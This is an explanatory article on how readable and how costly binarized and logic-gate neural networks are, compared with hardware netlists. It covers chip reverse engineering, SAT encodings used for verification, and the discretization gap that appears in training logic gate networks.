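# Binarized and logic-gate neural networks compared with hardware netlists: how readable they are and what they cost

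## Gate netlists, trained networks and what reverse engineering asks of each

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Most networks compute with continuous numbers, but in a few kinds every signal takes one of two values, so an engineer can write out the whole network as a Boolean circuit, the same kind of object as the digital logic on a chip. The two main families are binarized neural networks and logic gate networks. Researchers developed them mainly to make networks fast and efficient, but they also matter for interpretability, the study of how a network arrives at its outputs. Hardware engineers have spent decades working out what chips do from their gates and wires alone. Their methods apply to any network that is a circuit, and how well the methods work there may help explain what makes ordinary networks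 hard to read.

### Gates and netlists

A logic gate takes in bits, each 0 or 1, and gives out one bit. A truth table defines the gate completely by listing its output for every possible input. Three two-input gates are enough for a first example:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The truth table of a two-input gate has four rows, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues list all 16 in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), including degenerate ones such as "always 0" and "copy A and ignore B".

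A netlist is a description of a digital circuit as a list of gates and the wires that join them. Take the one-bit full adder, which does one column of a binary addition. It adds three bits (a digit from each number, plus the carry from the column to the right) and produces a sum bit and a new carry. Five gates do the job:

```
half_sum = XOR(a, b)
sum      = XOR(half_sum, c)
both     = AND(a, b)
passed   = AND(half_sum, c)
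carry    = OR(both, passed)
```

With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, `half_sum` is 0 and `both` is 1, so `sum` is 0 and `carry` is 1. Together, `carry` and `sum` give binary 10, or two, which is the correct total for 1 + 1 + 0.

Other netlists compute the same function. The wires `both` and `passed` are never 1 together, because `both` = 1 forces `half_sum` to 0, so an XOR could replace the final OR without changing the output. Nine NAND gates (a NAND is an AND with its output flipped) also make a full adder. An analyst with one of these versions cannot tell from the gates alone which one the designer had in mind.

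### What the analyst of an unknown chip has to work with

An engineer's source code contains names like `half_sum`, but the software that turns it into gates discards them. According to *Highway to HAL* (2019), a flat netlist has no descriptive labels, module boundaries or module hierarchy. In *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) use the field's term for what remains, a "sea of gates".

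In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) studied a small programmable chip in the iPhone 7, named Maggie in Apple's firmware. They recovered a netlist of 5,046 gates. Nothing in it showed which wires together carried one number, or which of those wires was the lowest bit. The design software had also merged logic across module boundaries.

Work on such a netlist usually starts with simplifying it. Klix's team deleted 594 buffers, which only pass a signal along, and 353 duplicate gates. They also broke compound elements into plain gates.

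Next the analyst traces fan-in cones. The fan-in cone of a wire is all the upstream gates and inputs that determine its value. In the full adder, the cone of `sum` holds two gates and the cone of `carry` holds four, with the `half_sum` gate in both. If 32 full adders are chained to add two 32-bit numbers, the lowest sum bit depends on two gates and three inputs, and the highest depends on 126 gates and all 65 inputs. An analyst who finds cones that grow steadily like this can guess that the circuit is an adder and use their sizes to put the bits in order. Klix and colleagues use this cue in their automated tools.

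The analyst then groups related gates. The bits of one number usually go through the same computation, so their cones look alike, and gates inside a module tend to have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip. Next, the analyst tries to identify the groups as known modules. On Maggie, the analyst followed chains of carry gates, gathered the logic around each chain, and used a solver to check whether the candidate computed A + B, A − B or a counter's step.

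What remains is to check equivalence. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, give the standard condition. If f_O is the function of the original circuit, f_R that of the recovered description, and n the number of input bits, then

f_R(x) = f_O(x) for every x in {0,1}ⁿ.

For the 32-bit adder, n is 65, which makes about 37 billion billion inputs, too many to try one by one. A SAT solver is a program that finds inputs making a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. Given the formula "these two circuits disagree", it can find an input where they differ, prove that there is none, or run out of time without settling the question. Tang and colleagues record a timeout as "unknown" and point out that an earlier tool, WolFEx, counted a timeout without a counterexample as a success.

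In practice, analysts don't follow these steps in order. *CRESS* (2026), a scheme for rating attacks on hardware, describes netlist analysis as exploratory and dependent on the target. At the start of their analysis, Klix's team found 36 wires with a missing end, but they could repair them only after they understood the surrounding circuitry.

The methods work fairly well on circuits that people designed. On Maggie, the team assigned 83% of the gates to some structure, partly by hand. In November 2026, Tang's group reported a system in which a language model directs the analysis tools. It recovered equivalent high-level descriptions for all 30 netlists of a 2022 contest. For one netlist, a candidate description kept failing the check, so the model ran tests near a boundary. They showed that the circuit used 511 when two operands summed to 511, but −512 when they summed to 512. The intermediate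 result was therefore a signed ten-bit number, and the proof succeeded once the description was corrected.

Like the simplest trained networks, the contest circuits have no memory. But engineers designed the contest circuits with many sums, products and comparisons, which are what the recognition tools look for. Training does not build circuits from standard parts, so it is unclear whether a trained circuit contains anything these tools would recognize.

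### The units of an ordinary network

An ordinary network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function φ, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The output y, the unit's activation, is a continuous number, and in a dense network it goes to every unit in the next layer. A gate with two inputs has a truth table of four rows, but nobody could write one down for a unit with a thousand continuous inputs.

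Researchers therefore describe units by what they respond to. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as a curved edge in a picture. A network would be fairly easy to read if each unit stood for one feature, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that single units often respond to several. One unit in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

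Sharkey and colleagues describe the reverse engineering of any object as decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the description, which is close to what the chip analysts do when they group, identify and check. The difference lies in the validation. A common way to decompose an ordinary network is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the network's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. The rewriting is never perfect:

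activations = (sum of the active features) + error

An explanation that leaves out the error, meaning everything the features missed, describes a slightly different network. The analyst can keep the error by adding "error nodes" to the diagram of the network, but some of the behavior may run through those nodes. A proof that two netlists are equivalent leaves no such error.

Some researchers now think the units were never this bad. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled units of early image models, and that architectural faults and weak tools account for most of the problem. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, Cammarata finds 99–100% of the units in the formerly unreadable last layer easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes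 a companion post on language models from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works. In that post, pruning the weakest 92% of unit activations in certain layers raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%.

If these results hold up, single units are much better places to look than most of the field believed. The resulting account is still approximate, because "easy to interpret" is a judgment about labels and the 2.9% of extra loss is also error. Researchers also disagree about where to put their effort. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose networks fully into interpretable components, has shifted toward work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.

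### What "easier to reverse engineer" can mean

Someone who says that a binary network is easier to reverse engineer than an ordinary one could mean any of these:

- Exact answers: an analyst can settle questions about the function for every possible input, for instance whether flipping a certain bit ever changes the output.
- A short description: an analyst can rewrite the network as something much smaller that computes the same function.
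- True meanings: an analyst can say what the parts stand for, and be right.

It is tempting to assume that they come as a package. The full adder shows that they don't. Here it is again as it might turn up in an unknown chip, with its names gone and its lines shuffled:

```
w7 = AND(w2, w5)
w1 = XOR(w5, w2)
w4 = XOR(w6, w1)
w8 = AND(w1, w6)
w3 = OR(w8, w7)
```

The inputs are `w2`, `w5` and `w6`, and the outputs are `w3` and `w4`. Trying all eight input combinations gives exact answers to questions about the circuit. For example, it shows that the outputs are never both 0 when `w6` is 1. The circuit is also easy to describe briefly: `w4` is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and `w3` is 1 when at least two are.

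It is harder to work out what the circuit means. If `w3` counts double, the two outputs give the number of ones among the inputs, and the circuit is an adder. But the same five gates could be used in a device that reads three sensors, with `w3` as their majority vote and `w4` as a parity bit, which helps a receiver detect a corrupted reading. Both interpretations fit all eight rows of the truth table, so no further experiment on these gates can decide between them. The analyst has to find out whether `w3` goes to the next column of an addition or to an alarm. Even if the analyst knows that the circuit is an adder, the function does not show which input was the carry, because both outputs depend only on how many inputs are 1. `w6` enters late, which hints that it is the carry, but a designer could have swapped the inputs without changing the result.

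Other circuits offer different combinations of exact answers, a short description and the right meaning. In the nine-NAND adder, every exact answer is the same as before, but the description is nearly twice as long and the wires carry only the opposites of `both` and `passed`. For a large multiplier, an analyst can have a short description and the right meaning ("this is A times B") but still lack the exact answer, because conventional equivalence checkers struggle with netlists rich in multiplication, as Tang and colleagues note.

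Maggie is the most telling case because even experts got stuck on what the circuit meant. Klix's team condensed the chip's data processing into a Python script that reproduced its recorded outputs, which is a weaker test than equivalence on all inputs but a good one in practice. They could run the algorithm but lacked the knowledge to understand it, so they gave the script to a signal processing specialist, who didn't need to know anything about the gates. The script turned out to contain standard filters and a feedback controller, which keeps a small vibration motor on a set course so that the iPhone's motionless home button seems to click. Karadağ and colleagues call this stage "sensemaking" and find it largely unexplored, since the literature so far proposes only manual analysis by experts. Hardware reverse engineering has strong tools for producing exact answers and short descriptions,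 but offers much less help with working out what a circuit means.

### Two families of binary network

A binarized neural network keeps the layout of an ordinary network but restricts its weights and activations to two values, usually +1 and −1, so that a unit's weighted sum reduces to counting bits. A logic gate network has no weights. Instead, training picks which of the sixteen possible two-input gates each unit becomes. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this architecture "netlist-like" in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*.

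Binarized networks are usually dense, as Petersen and colleagues point out. A unit with a thousand binary inputs has a truth table of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, even though the rule behind the table is short. The truth table of a unit in a logic gate network has four rows. This difference could help explain why ordinary networks are hard to read. If continuous values are the main obstacle, both families should be much more readable. If density matters more, the advantage should belong mostly to logic gate networks. Neither family comes with labels, so if missing labels are the main problem, both could be exactly specified and still about as obscure as the networks they replace.

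The first question is how readable binarized and logic-gate networks are, which has to be asked separately for exact answers, short descriptions and true meanings. The second is how accurate they are and whether anyone can train them at the size that practical tasks need, since a more readable network is of limited use if it is much less accurate or can't be trained at that size. The third is how much continuous values contribute to the difficulty of reading ordinary networks, compared with density, size and the lack of labelled parts.

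## Binarized neural networks written as Boolean formulas

A binarized neuron takes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear step, as an ordinary unit does, but its inputs x, its weights w and its output y can each be only +1 or −1:

y = +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0, otherwise −1

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, showed how to train deep networks of such neurons.

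### From multiplication to counting

The product of two such values is +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. With 1 standing for +1 and 0 for −1, that is the truth table of XNOR, an XOR gate with its output flipped. Suppose p of the n products are +1. The other n − p are −1, so the sum is p − (n − p) = 2p − n. The number p is a popcount, the number of ones among a set of bits, and the neuron outputs 1 exactly when

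p ≥ (n − b)/2

After training, the weights are constants, so the XNOR gates are no longer needed. A weight of +1 passes its input through, and a weight of −1 negates it. Each neuron is then a vote among literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation.

Take a neuron with five inputs, weights (+, −, +, +, −) and b = −1. The threshold is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least three of x₁, NOT x₂, x₃, x₄ and NOT x₅ are true. For one particular input:

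| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Product | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Product as a bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The products add up to 1, the offset brings the total to 0, and the neuron outputs +1. Counting gives the same answer, because three of the bits are 1.

### Folding batch normalization into the threshold

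Most binarized networks have another step between the sum and the sign. Batch normalization, a standard aid to training, shifts and rescales each unit's sum s:

z = α(s − μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s, and training sets α and γ. All four are real numbers, which looks like trouble for a Boolean formula. But they stay fixed once training is over, and only the sign of z matters. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 means

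w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ μ − b − σγ/α

The left side of the inequality is always a whole number, so rounding the right side up doesn't affect whether the inequality holds. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces all the real-valued parameters with one integer, C = ⌈μ − b − σγ/α⌉. The equivalent threshold on the popcount is D = ⌈(n + C)/2⌉.

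The paper's example has two inputs with weights (+, −), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side is about −1.27, so C = −1 and D = 1. The neuron outputs 1 when at least one of x₁ and NOT x₂ is true, so it is an OR gate with one inverted input.

If α is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the threshold becomes an upper limit and must be rounded down. Narodytska's team change the rounding but don't reverse the inequality. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) handles both correctly. A formula with the inequality in the wrong direction would describe a different network, but the error is easy to fix, since "at most k" of n literals is the same as "at least n − k" of their negations.

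### How training arrives at two-valued weights

Training normally changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error, which is impossible when a weight can only be +1 or −1. Courbariaux and colleagues therefore keep a real-valued "shadow" copy of each weight, between −1 and 1. The network computes with the sign of the copy, and training updates the copy itself. If a shadow weight starts at 0.03 and each step subtracts 0.01, the binary weight stays at +1 for three steps and flips to −1 on the fourth, when the shadow weight becomes negative.

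The sign function causes a second problem. It is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true gradient is zero and no error signal can pass back through it. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which more or less pretends that the sign function isn't there. If q = sign(r), and g_q is the gradient of the error with respect to q, training uses

g_r = g_q if |r| ≤ 1, otherwise 0

This differs from the gradient of the function the network computes, but it works well in practice. Courbariaux and colleagues found that removing the cutoff at |r| = 1 made performance significantly worse. Neither the finished network nor its formula uses the shadow weights.

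### The layers that often stay non-binary

The first layer usually takes pixels with 256 brightness levels as input. An engineer can split each pixel into its eight bits, but those bits have weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the neuron can no longer simply count bits. Narodytska's team avoid this by reducing each pixel to one bit before the first layer, which lowered their network's accuracy by less than one percent. Jia and Rinard instead round each pixel to a small number of levels and represent the level by several bits of equal weight, which the neuron can count.

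The last layer normally has no sign step. It produces one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. A Boolean formula can still represent this exactly, as the encoding below shows.

Some networks called binarized are only partly binary. In *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe the popular kind as having "some" binarized weights, and built a verifier for networks that mix binarized and ordinary components. The ordinary components need real arithmetic, so counting bits alone can't describe such a network.

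### Why nobody lists the combinations

The five-input neuron is small enough to write out in full. Call its literals a, b, c, d and e, in order, and let abc mean "a AND b AND c":

```
output = abc OR abd OR abe OR acd OR ace
         OR ade OR bcd OR bce OR bde OR cde
```

The formula has ten terms because there are ten ways to choose three literals from five. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 500 needs one term for each way to choose 500 literals from 1,000, or about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ terms. Rewriting the formula in this flat form can't reduce that number. For each choice of 500 literals, there is an input that makes exactly those literals true, and only the term that contains all of them can cover that input.

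The way out is to add auxiliary variables, which stand for intermediate results in the same way as the internal wires of a circuit. Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, gives two such methods. (A cardinality constraint limits how many of a set of literals may be true. CNF, the form that most SAT solvers read, is a list of clauses that must all hold, each an OR of literals.)

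Sinz's sequential counter reads the literals one at a time. Let r(i, j) mean "at least j of the first i literals are true". That can happen in two ways: either j of the earlier literals were already true, or j − 1 of them were and the new one is true as well:

r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) OR (lᵢ AND r(i−1, j−1))

For the input in the earlier table, the counter fills in like this:

| Literal read | Its value | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
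|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NOT x₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell is the neuron's output. Each cell needs only an AND and an OR, and the number of cells is the number of inputs times the threshold.

The other method, the parallel counter, splits the literals into halves, counts each half and adds the two results as binary numbers. It consists almost entirely of full adders, the five-gate circuit from the previous section. For 1,000 literals, it needs 990 full adders, at most nine half adders (which add two bits) and a comparison with the threshold.

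Sinz's formulas give these sizes for the constraint "at most 500 of 1,000 literals are true":

| Method | Auxiliary variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every forbidden combination | 0 | about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ |
| Sequential counter | 499,500 | 999,499 |
| Parallel counter | at most 1,998 | at most 6,967 |

These figures are for a constraint that must hold. A neuron's output has to be 1 when the count reaches the threshold and 0 when it doesn't, and covering both cases roughly doubles the number of clauses in either counter.

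The smaller formula is not necessarily easier to solve. SAT solvers rely heavily on unit propagation, which infers that the last literal in a clause must be true when all the others are false. With the sequential counter, propagation alone detects that too many literals are true, whereas with the parallel counter the solver may have to search. According to *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver* (2018), earlier work found the parallel counter slow. Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, confirm that it still has the fewest clauses of any known method when the threshold is a large fraction of the inputs. They improved on it for small thresholds, and one of their new encodings did well on some benchmarks despite weaker propagation, so they doubt that strong propagation is as essential as solver designers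 have assumed.

### A formula for the whole network

Narodytska and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to verify properties of a deep network through an exact Boolean formula for it. They fold each neuron's batch normalization into its threshold, turn its weights into a list of literals, build a sequential counter over the list, and tie the counter's last cell to a variable for the neuron's output. Those output variables are then the inputs of the next layer. The formula for the network joins the layers with AND:

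Network(x, class) = Layer₁(x, x₂) AND Layer₂(x₂, x₃) AND … AND Output(x_d, class)

The output layer compares the class scores in pairs. Subtracting one score from another cancels every input that has the same weight for both classes and doubles the contribution of every other input. Each comparison is therefore another count against a threshold, and the network outputs the class that wins all its comparisons.

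To check a property of the network, the analyst adds conditions to the formula. For example, given an image of a 7, the conditions might be that no pixel changes by more than one brightness level and that the network's answer is not "7". A solution is an altered image that the network misclassifies. If the solver proves that there is no solution, no such image exists. The analyst can also combine the formulas of two networks and require that their answers differ for the same input, which is the equivalence check that chip analysts run on netlists.

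Narodytska's team trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and on two harder variants. Each network had 500 hidden neurons, 200 in the first layer and 100 in each of three more. The formulas had about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses on average, and the largest had about 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. These sizes depend on the question each formula encodes, which here covered only small changes to one image. The team note that the pixel values also affect the size, probably because allowing only small changes fixes many of the input bits. If all 784 pixels were free and the thresholds lay near the middle, the first layer's counters alone would need about 200 × 784 × 392 cells, or 61 million.

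Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe the same growth in general terms, saying that a network with only a few hundred neurons can easily produce millions of variables and clauses. Their estimate assumes a compact encoding in which the size for each neuron is proportional to its number of inputs. The size of the sequential counter encoding also grows with the threshold, so it produces larger formulas for wide layers.

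Most of this bulk comes from the language of clauses. Jia and Rinard extended a SAT solver so that it could reason about counts directly, and Yang and colleagues developed the idea further. In the input format of Yang's group, the whole five-input neuron fits on one line:

```
b 1 -2 3 4 -5 0 3 6 0
```

The `b` marks a binarized neuron. The five literals follow, with a minus sign for negation, and a 0 ends the list. The 3 is the threshold, the 6 is the number of the output variable, and the last 0 ends the line. In this format, the hidden layers of the 500-neuron network take up 500 lines, but those lines contain nearly 197,000 literals, one for each connection. The number of literals is a fairer measure of how much an analyst would have to read.

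### The same network as a circuit

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, worked on the problem at the same time, using methods closer to chip design. They describe each neuron as a hardware module that applies XNOR to inputs and weights, counts the ones and compares the count with a threshold. They connect these modules into a circuit for the network, then add a module that outputs 1 only if the network does something undesirable, such as reporting a priority-road sign and a stop sign at once with high confidence. The standard chip-design tools Yosys and ABC translate the combined circuit into clauses.

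Their main contribution is to share work between neurons. All the neurons in a dense layer read the same inputs. If two of them also have the same weights on some group of inputs, the partial count over that group is the same for both, and the circuit can compute it once. When a set I of neurons shares a group J of inputs, the saving is

(|I| − 1) × |J|

In one of their examples, two neurons share a count over two inputs and another pair shares a count over four, which saves six repeated input counts in total. Larger layers allow larger savings. Two neurons with 1,000 random binary weights would agree on about 500 of them, so the circuit could count those 500 inputs once instead of twice. Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single best group to share is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They use a fast greedy search instead, which halved solving times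 in most of their tests.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, contain even more repetition. A 3 × 3 binary filter has only 2⁹ = 512 possible versions, and Courbariaux and colleagues found that only 42% of the filters were unique in their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. This repetition makes the circuit smaller but doesn't divide it into meaningful parts. Two neurons may share a count because some of their weights happen to match, and the greedy search determines which matches are used.

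### What an exact neuron leaves unexplained

The formula accounts for the network's behavior completely, with no error term like the one a sparse autoencoder leaves. Every variable has a precise definition, but the definitions of the auxiliary variables are of little use to a reader. In a first-layer neuron, for example, r(300, 120) means "at least 120 of the first 300 literals are true", and which pixels come first depends only on the order in which the encoder listed them.

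Chip analysts' methods would run into a different difficulty. A tool that recognizes adders would find many of them in a circuit built from parallel counters, but these adders do the counting, which is much the same in every neuron. Neurons differ in which inputs they negate and where their thresholds lie. Fan-in cones help identify an adder because they grow steadily, but they don't help here. In a dense binarized network, every neuron in a layer depends on the same inputs, and from the second layer on, every cone contains the whole previous layer.

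The neurons are also wide. Courbariaux's MNIST network has three hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, so each neuron in the second and third layers has 4,096 input bits. In one of Jia and Rinard's networks, the thresholds averaged 148 and went as high as 364, which requires at least 364 inputs. Adding a penalty on high thresholds during training brought the average below 3. But the neurons still had most of their inputs, because the share of weights equal to zero, which disconnect their inputs, rose only from 82% to 87%.

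Binarization may even make a neuron harder to read in one respect. The weights of an ordinary unit differ in size, so an analyst can start with the largest and set the smallest aside. In a binarized neuron, all nonzero weights have the same size, so the analyst has no reason to look at one of their inputs before another. In the earlier example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 500, if the inputs were random, flipping any one of them would change the output equally often, about one time in 40.

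## How a network is trained directly as logic gates

A binarized neuron can have thousands of inputs, but a unit in a logic gate network has only two and no weights, so training can change only which of the sixteen two-input gates it is. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues calculate in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that a network with six layers of 64,000 gates, a size used for handwritten digits, allows about 10⁴⁶²³⁸² combinations of gates, too many to search directly. The method that Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022 makes each choice of gate continuous, so that ordinary gradient-based training can adjust it, and rounds it to a single gate at the end.

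### From pixels to bits

Logic gates operate on bits, so the input must first be encoded as bits. For handwritten digits, one bit per pixel is enough. For the color photographs of CIFAR-10, Petersen and colleagues compare each color value with several thresholds. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a value of 0.6 becomes the bits 1, 1, 0. Ordinary binary would need only two bits for these four levels, but each bit in this "thermometer" code simply tells whether the color value is at least as bright as one threshold. A photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, so three thresholds turn it into 9,216 bits. The larger networks use 31 thresholds, which give 95,232 bits.

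The program picks two inputs for each unit at random from the previous layer, and these connections never change. The networks have four to eight layers of equal width. A random number generator can reproduce the wiring from its seed, so a stored network needs little more than four bits per unit to record which of the sixteen gates it uses.

Because each unit has only two inputs, fan-in cones stay small. A first-layer unit depends on two input bits, a second-layer unit on at most four, and an output of a six-layer network on at most 2⁶ = 64. A digit image has 784 pixels, so each output bit depends on at most about a twelfth of the image, whereas every neuron in a dense binarized network depends on every pixel.

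### Gates as formulas

Gradient-based training relies on small changes having small effects, and the output of a gate can only jump between 0 and 1. During training, Petersen's team therefore let each wire carry any number from 0 to 1 and treat it as the probability that the wire is 1. If A is 1 with probability a, and B is independently 1 with probability b, then both are 1 with probability ab, so the formula ab replaces AND. The same reasoning gives a formula for every gate:

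| Gate | Formula | Value at a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Opposite gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | Always 1 |
| A AND B | ab | 0.18 | NAND |
| A AND NOT B | a − ab | 0.72 | NOT A OR B |
| Copy A | a | 0.9 | NOT A |
| B AND NOT A | b − ab | 0.02 | A OR NOT B |
| Copy B | b | 0.2 | NOT B |
| A XOR B | a + b − 2ab | 0.74 | XNOR |
| A OR B | a + b − ab | 0.92 | NOR |

The formula for each opposite gate is 1 minus the formula in its row.

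If a and b are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas reproduce the truth tables. For values in between, they only approximate the probability that the gate outputs 1, because they assume the inputs are independent, and two wires may depend on the same upstream gates. For example, an XOR gate with the same wire on both inputs always outputs 0, but if that wire carries 0.5, the formula gives 0.5.

### A mixture of gates at each unit

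The choice of gate must become gradual too. Each unit has sixteen adjustable numbers w, one per gate, which a softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / (exp(w₀) + … + exp(w₁₅))

The unit's output is the average of the sixteen formulas, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose that only two gates are still in contention at some unit, AND with probability 0.6 and OR with probability 0.4. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the output is

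0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.476

If a higher output would reduce the network's error, the gradient shifts probability toward OR. Increasing wᵢ changes the output at the rate pᵢ × (fᵢ − output), where fᵢ is the value of gate i's formula. For OR, that is 0.4 × (0.92 − 0.476), or about +0.18, and for AND it is about −0.18, so training raises OR's wᵢ and lowers AND's. Over many examples, one gate usually becomes more probable than the others. *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) describes the process as a competition in which gates gain weight by doing better than the current mixture.

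### Hardening and the class vote

Hardening replaces each mixture with its most probable gate, so the example unit becomes an AND gate. Its inputs now come from other hardened gates, so they are 0 or 1. If 0.9 becomes 1 and 0.2 becomes 0, the unit outputs 0, where the mixture gave 0.476. Differences like this occur throughout the network, and some change its answer. The discretization gap is the accuracy lost when the soft network used in training is hardened into a circuit.

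Petersen's team divide the last layer's outputs into equal groups, one for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most ones. With 1,000 outputs and ten classes, each group has 100 bits. A single bit per class would not be enough, because several classes could output 1 at once and tie. During training, the program adds up the soft values in each group and divides the sum by a constant to get the class's score.

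Adders do this counting in the finished circuit. A chip analyst's tools should recognize them, but they appear only at the output, unlike the adders in a binarized network. The six-layer digit network has 6,400 output bits for each digit, and each bit depends on at most 64 pixels.

Trained networks use some of the sixteen gates more than others. In a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, Petersen and colleagues found many AND, OR, NAND and NOR gates in the first layer. The middle layers had more gates that copy or negate one input, and XOR and XNOR gates were the most common in the last layer.

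### Where the discretization gap comes from

Petersen's team found that hardening reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by less than 0.1%. Yousefi and colleagues report a loss of around 3% on CIFAR-10, which grew as they added layers. In their network, the probabilities for 49.81% of the gates were about as evenly spread after training as before. They call these gates "unused", although the gates are still connected and hardening still has to pick a logic function for each.

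Kim splits the gap into a selection gap and a computation gap. In the example unit, replacing the mixture with AND while the inputs are still 0.9 and 0.2 lowers the output from 0.476 to 0.18, which is the selection gap. Rounding the inputs then lowers the output to 0, which is the computation gap. Kim measures both as differences in the accuracy of the whole network. The computation gap disappears if the network's inputs are bits, because once every unit is a single gate, every wire carries exactly 0 or 1. Networks with thermometer-coded inputs therefore have only a selection gap.

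The selection gap arises because a mixture of gates can produce a useful value that no single gate in it could, which Kim calls hedging. Training tests only the mixture, so the gate that hardening selects may perform badly on its own.

An obvious remedy is to use single gates during training as well. Yousefi's team do this by adding random numbers, known as Gumbel noise, to the sixteen numbers at each unit and using the gate with the highest total. This amounts to drawing a gate at random according to its probability. The gradient still comes from the soft mixture, so this is a version of the straight-through estimator that binarized networks use. The method reduced the gap by 98% and left no gates unsettled. The team attribute much of this to the noise, which they show mathematically steers training away from sharply curved regions of the error surface, where a small change such as rounding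 can greatly increase the error.

Kim tested this explanation by separating the noise from the use of single gates. The table gives the largest selection gap that occurred during training, in percentage points, for six-layer networks on digit images with one-bit pixels:

| Used in training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of gates | 24 | 40 |
| One gate at a time | 0 | 1 |

Single gates therefore close the gap, while noise alone made it wider. However, the figures for mixtures are extreme because they come from the highest "temperature" Kim tried. The temperature divides the sixteen numbers before the softmax, so a higher one keeps the mixtures more even. By the end of training, even these gaps had shrunk to 0.6 and 2.1 points. The effect of noise also seems to depend on the experimental setup, because noise alone helped somewhat in Yousefi's comparison on CIFAR-10.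 Both studies found that using single gates reduces the gap more than noise alone does.

Random selection also has a weakness at low temperatures. Kim found that accuracy on the digits fell from about 98% to about 50%, because nearly all of each update went to whichever gate the noise picked. Kim's remedy, CAGE, keeps the temperature used for the gradient high while the gate choices are uncertain and lowers it as they become more certain. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already applied a related idea to logic gate networks, using a low temperature to select gates and a high one for the gradient.

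### Why a small gap is not enough

Always using the most probable gate during training reduces the selection gap to exactly zero, but this only means that the circuit performs as well after training as it did during training. A different choice of gates might do much better. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) proves that hardening can fall far short of the best circuit even when the soft network is perfect and every unit assigns almost all its probability to one gate.

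The proof uses a group of 10,000 output gates that should produce a count of 100. Each gate is "always 0" with probability 99% and "always 1" with probability 1%, so the soft count is correct at 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Hardening turns every gate into "always 0", and the count drops to 0. Any circuit with 100 of the gates set to "always 1" would have been correct, but a procedure that handles each gate separately cannot find one.

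Real networks are unlikely to be this bad, but Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10 also suggest that certainty is a poor guide. The evenness of a unit's probabilities correlated only weakly with how much hardening that unit changed the error, with average rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and network. A better predictor is the change in the unit's output (−0.296 in the example, from 0.476 to 0.18) multiplied by the gradient of the error. Its correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.99. Gerlach also tried using this predictor to choose better gates than the most probable ones, but this failed because the predictor is reliable only for small changes and the gates it selected changed the output a lot.

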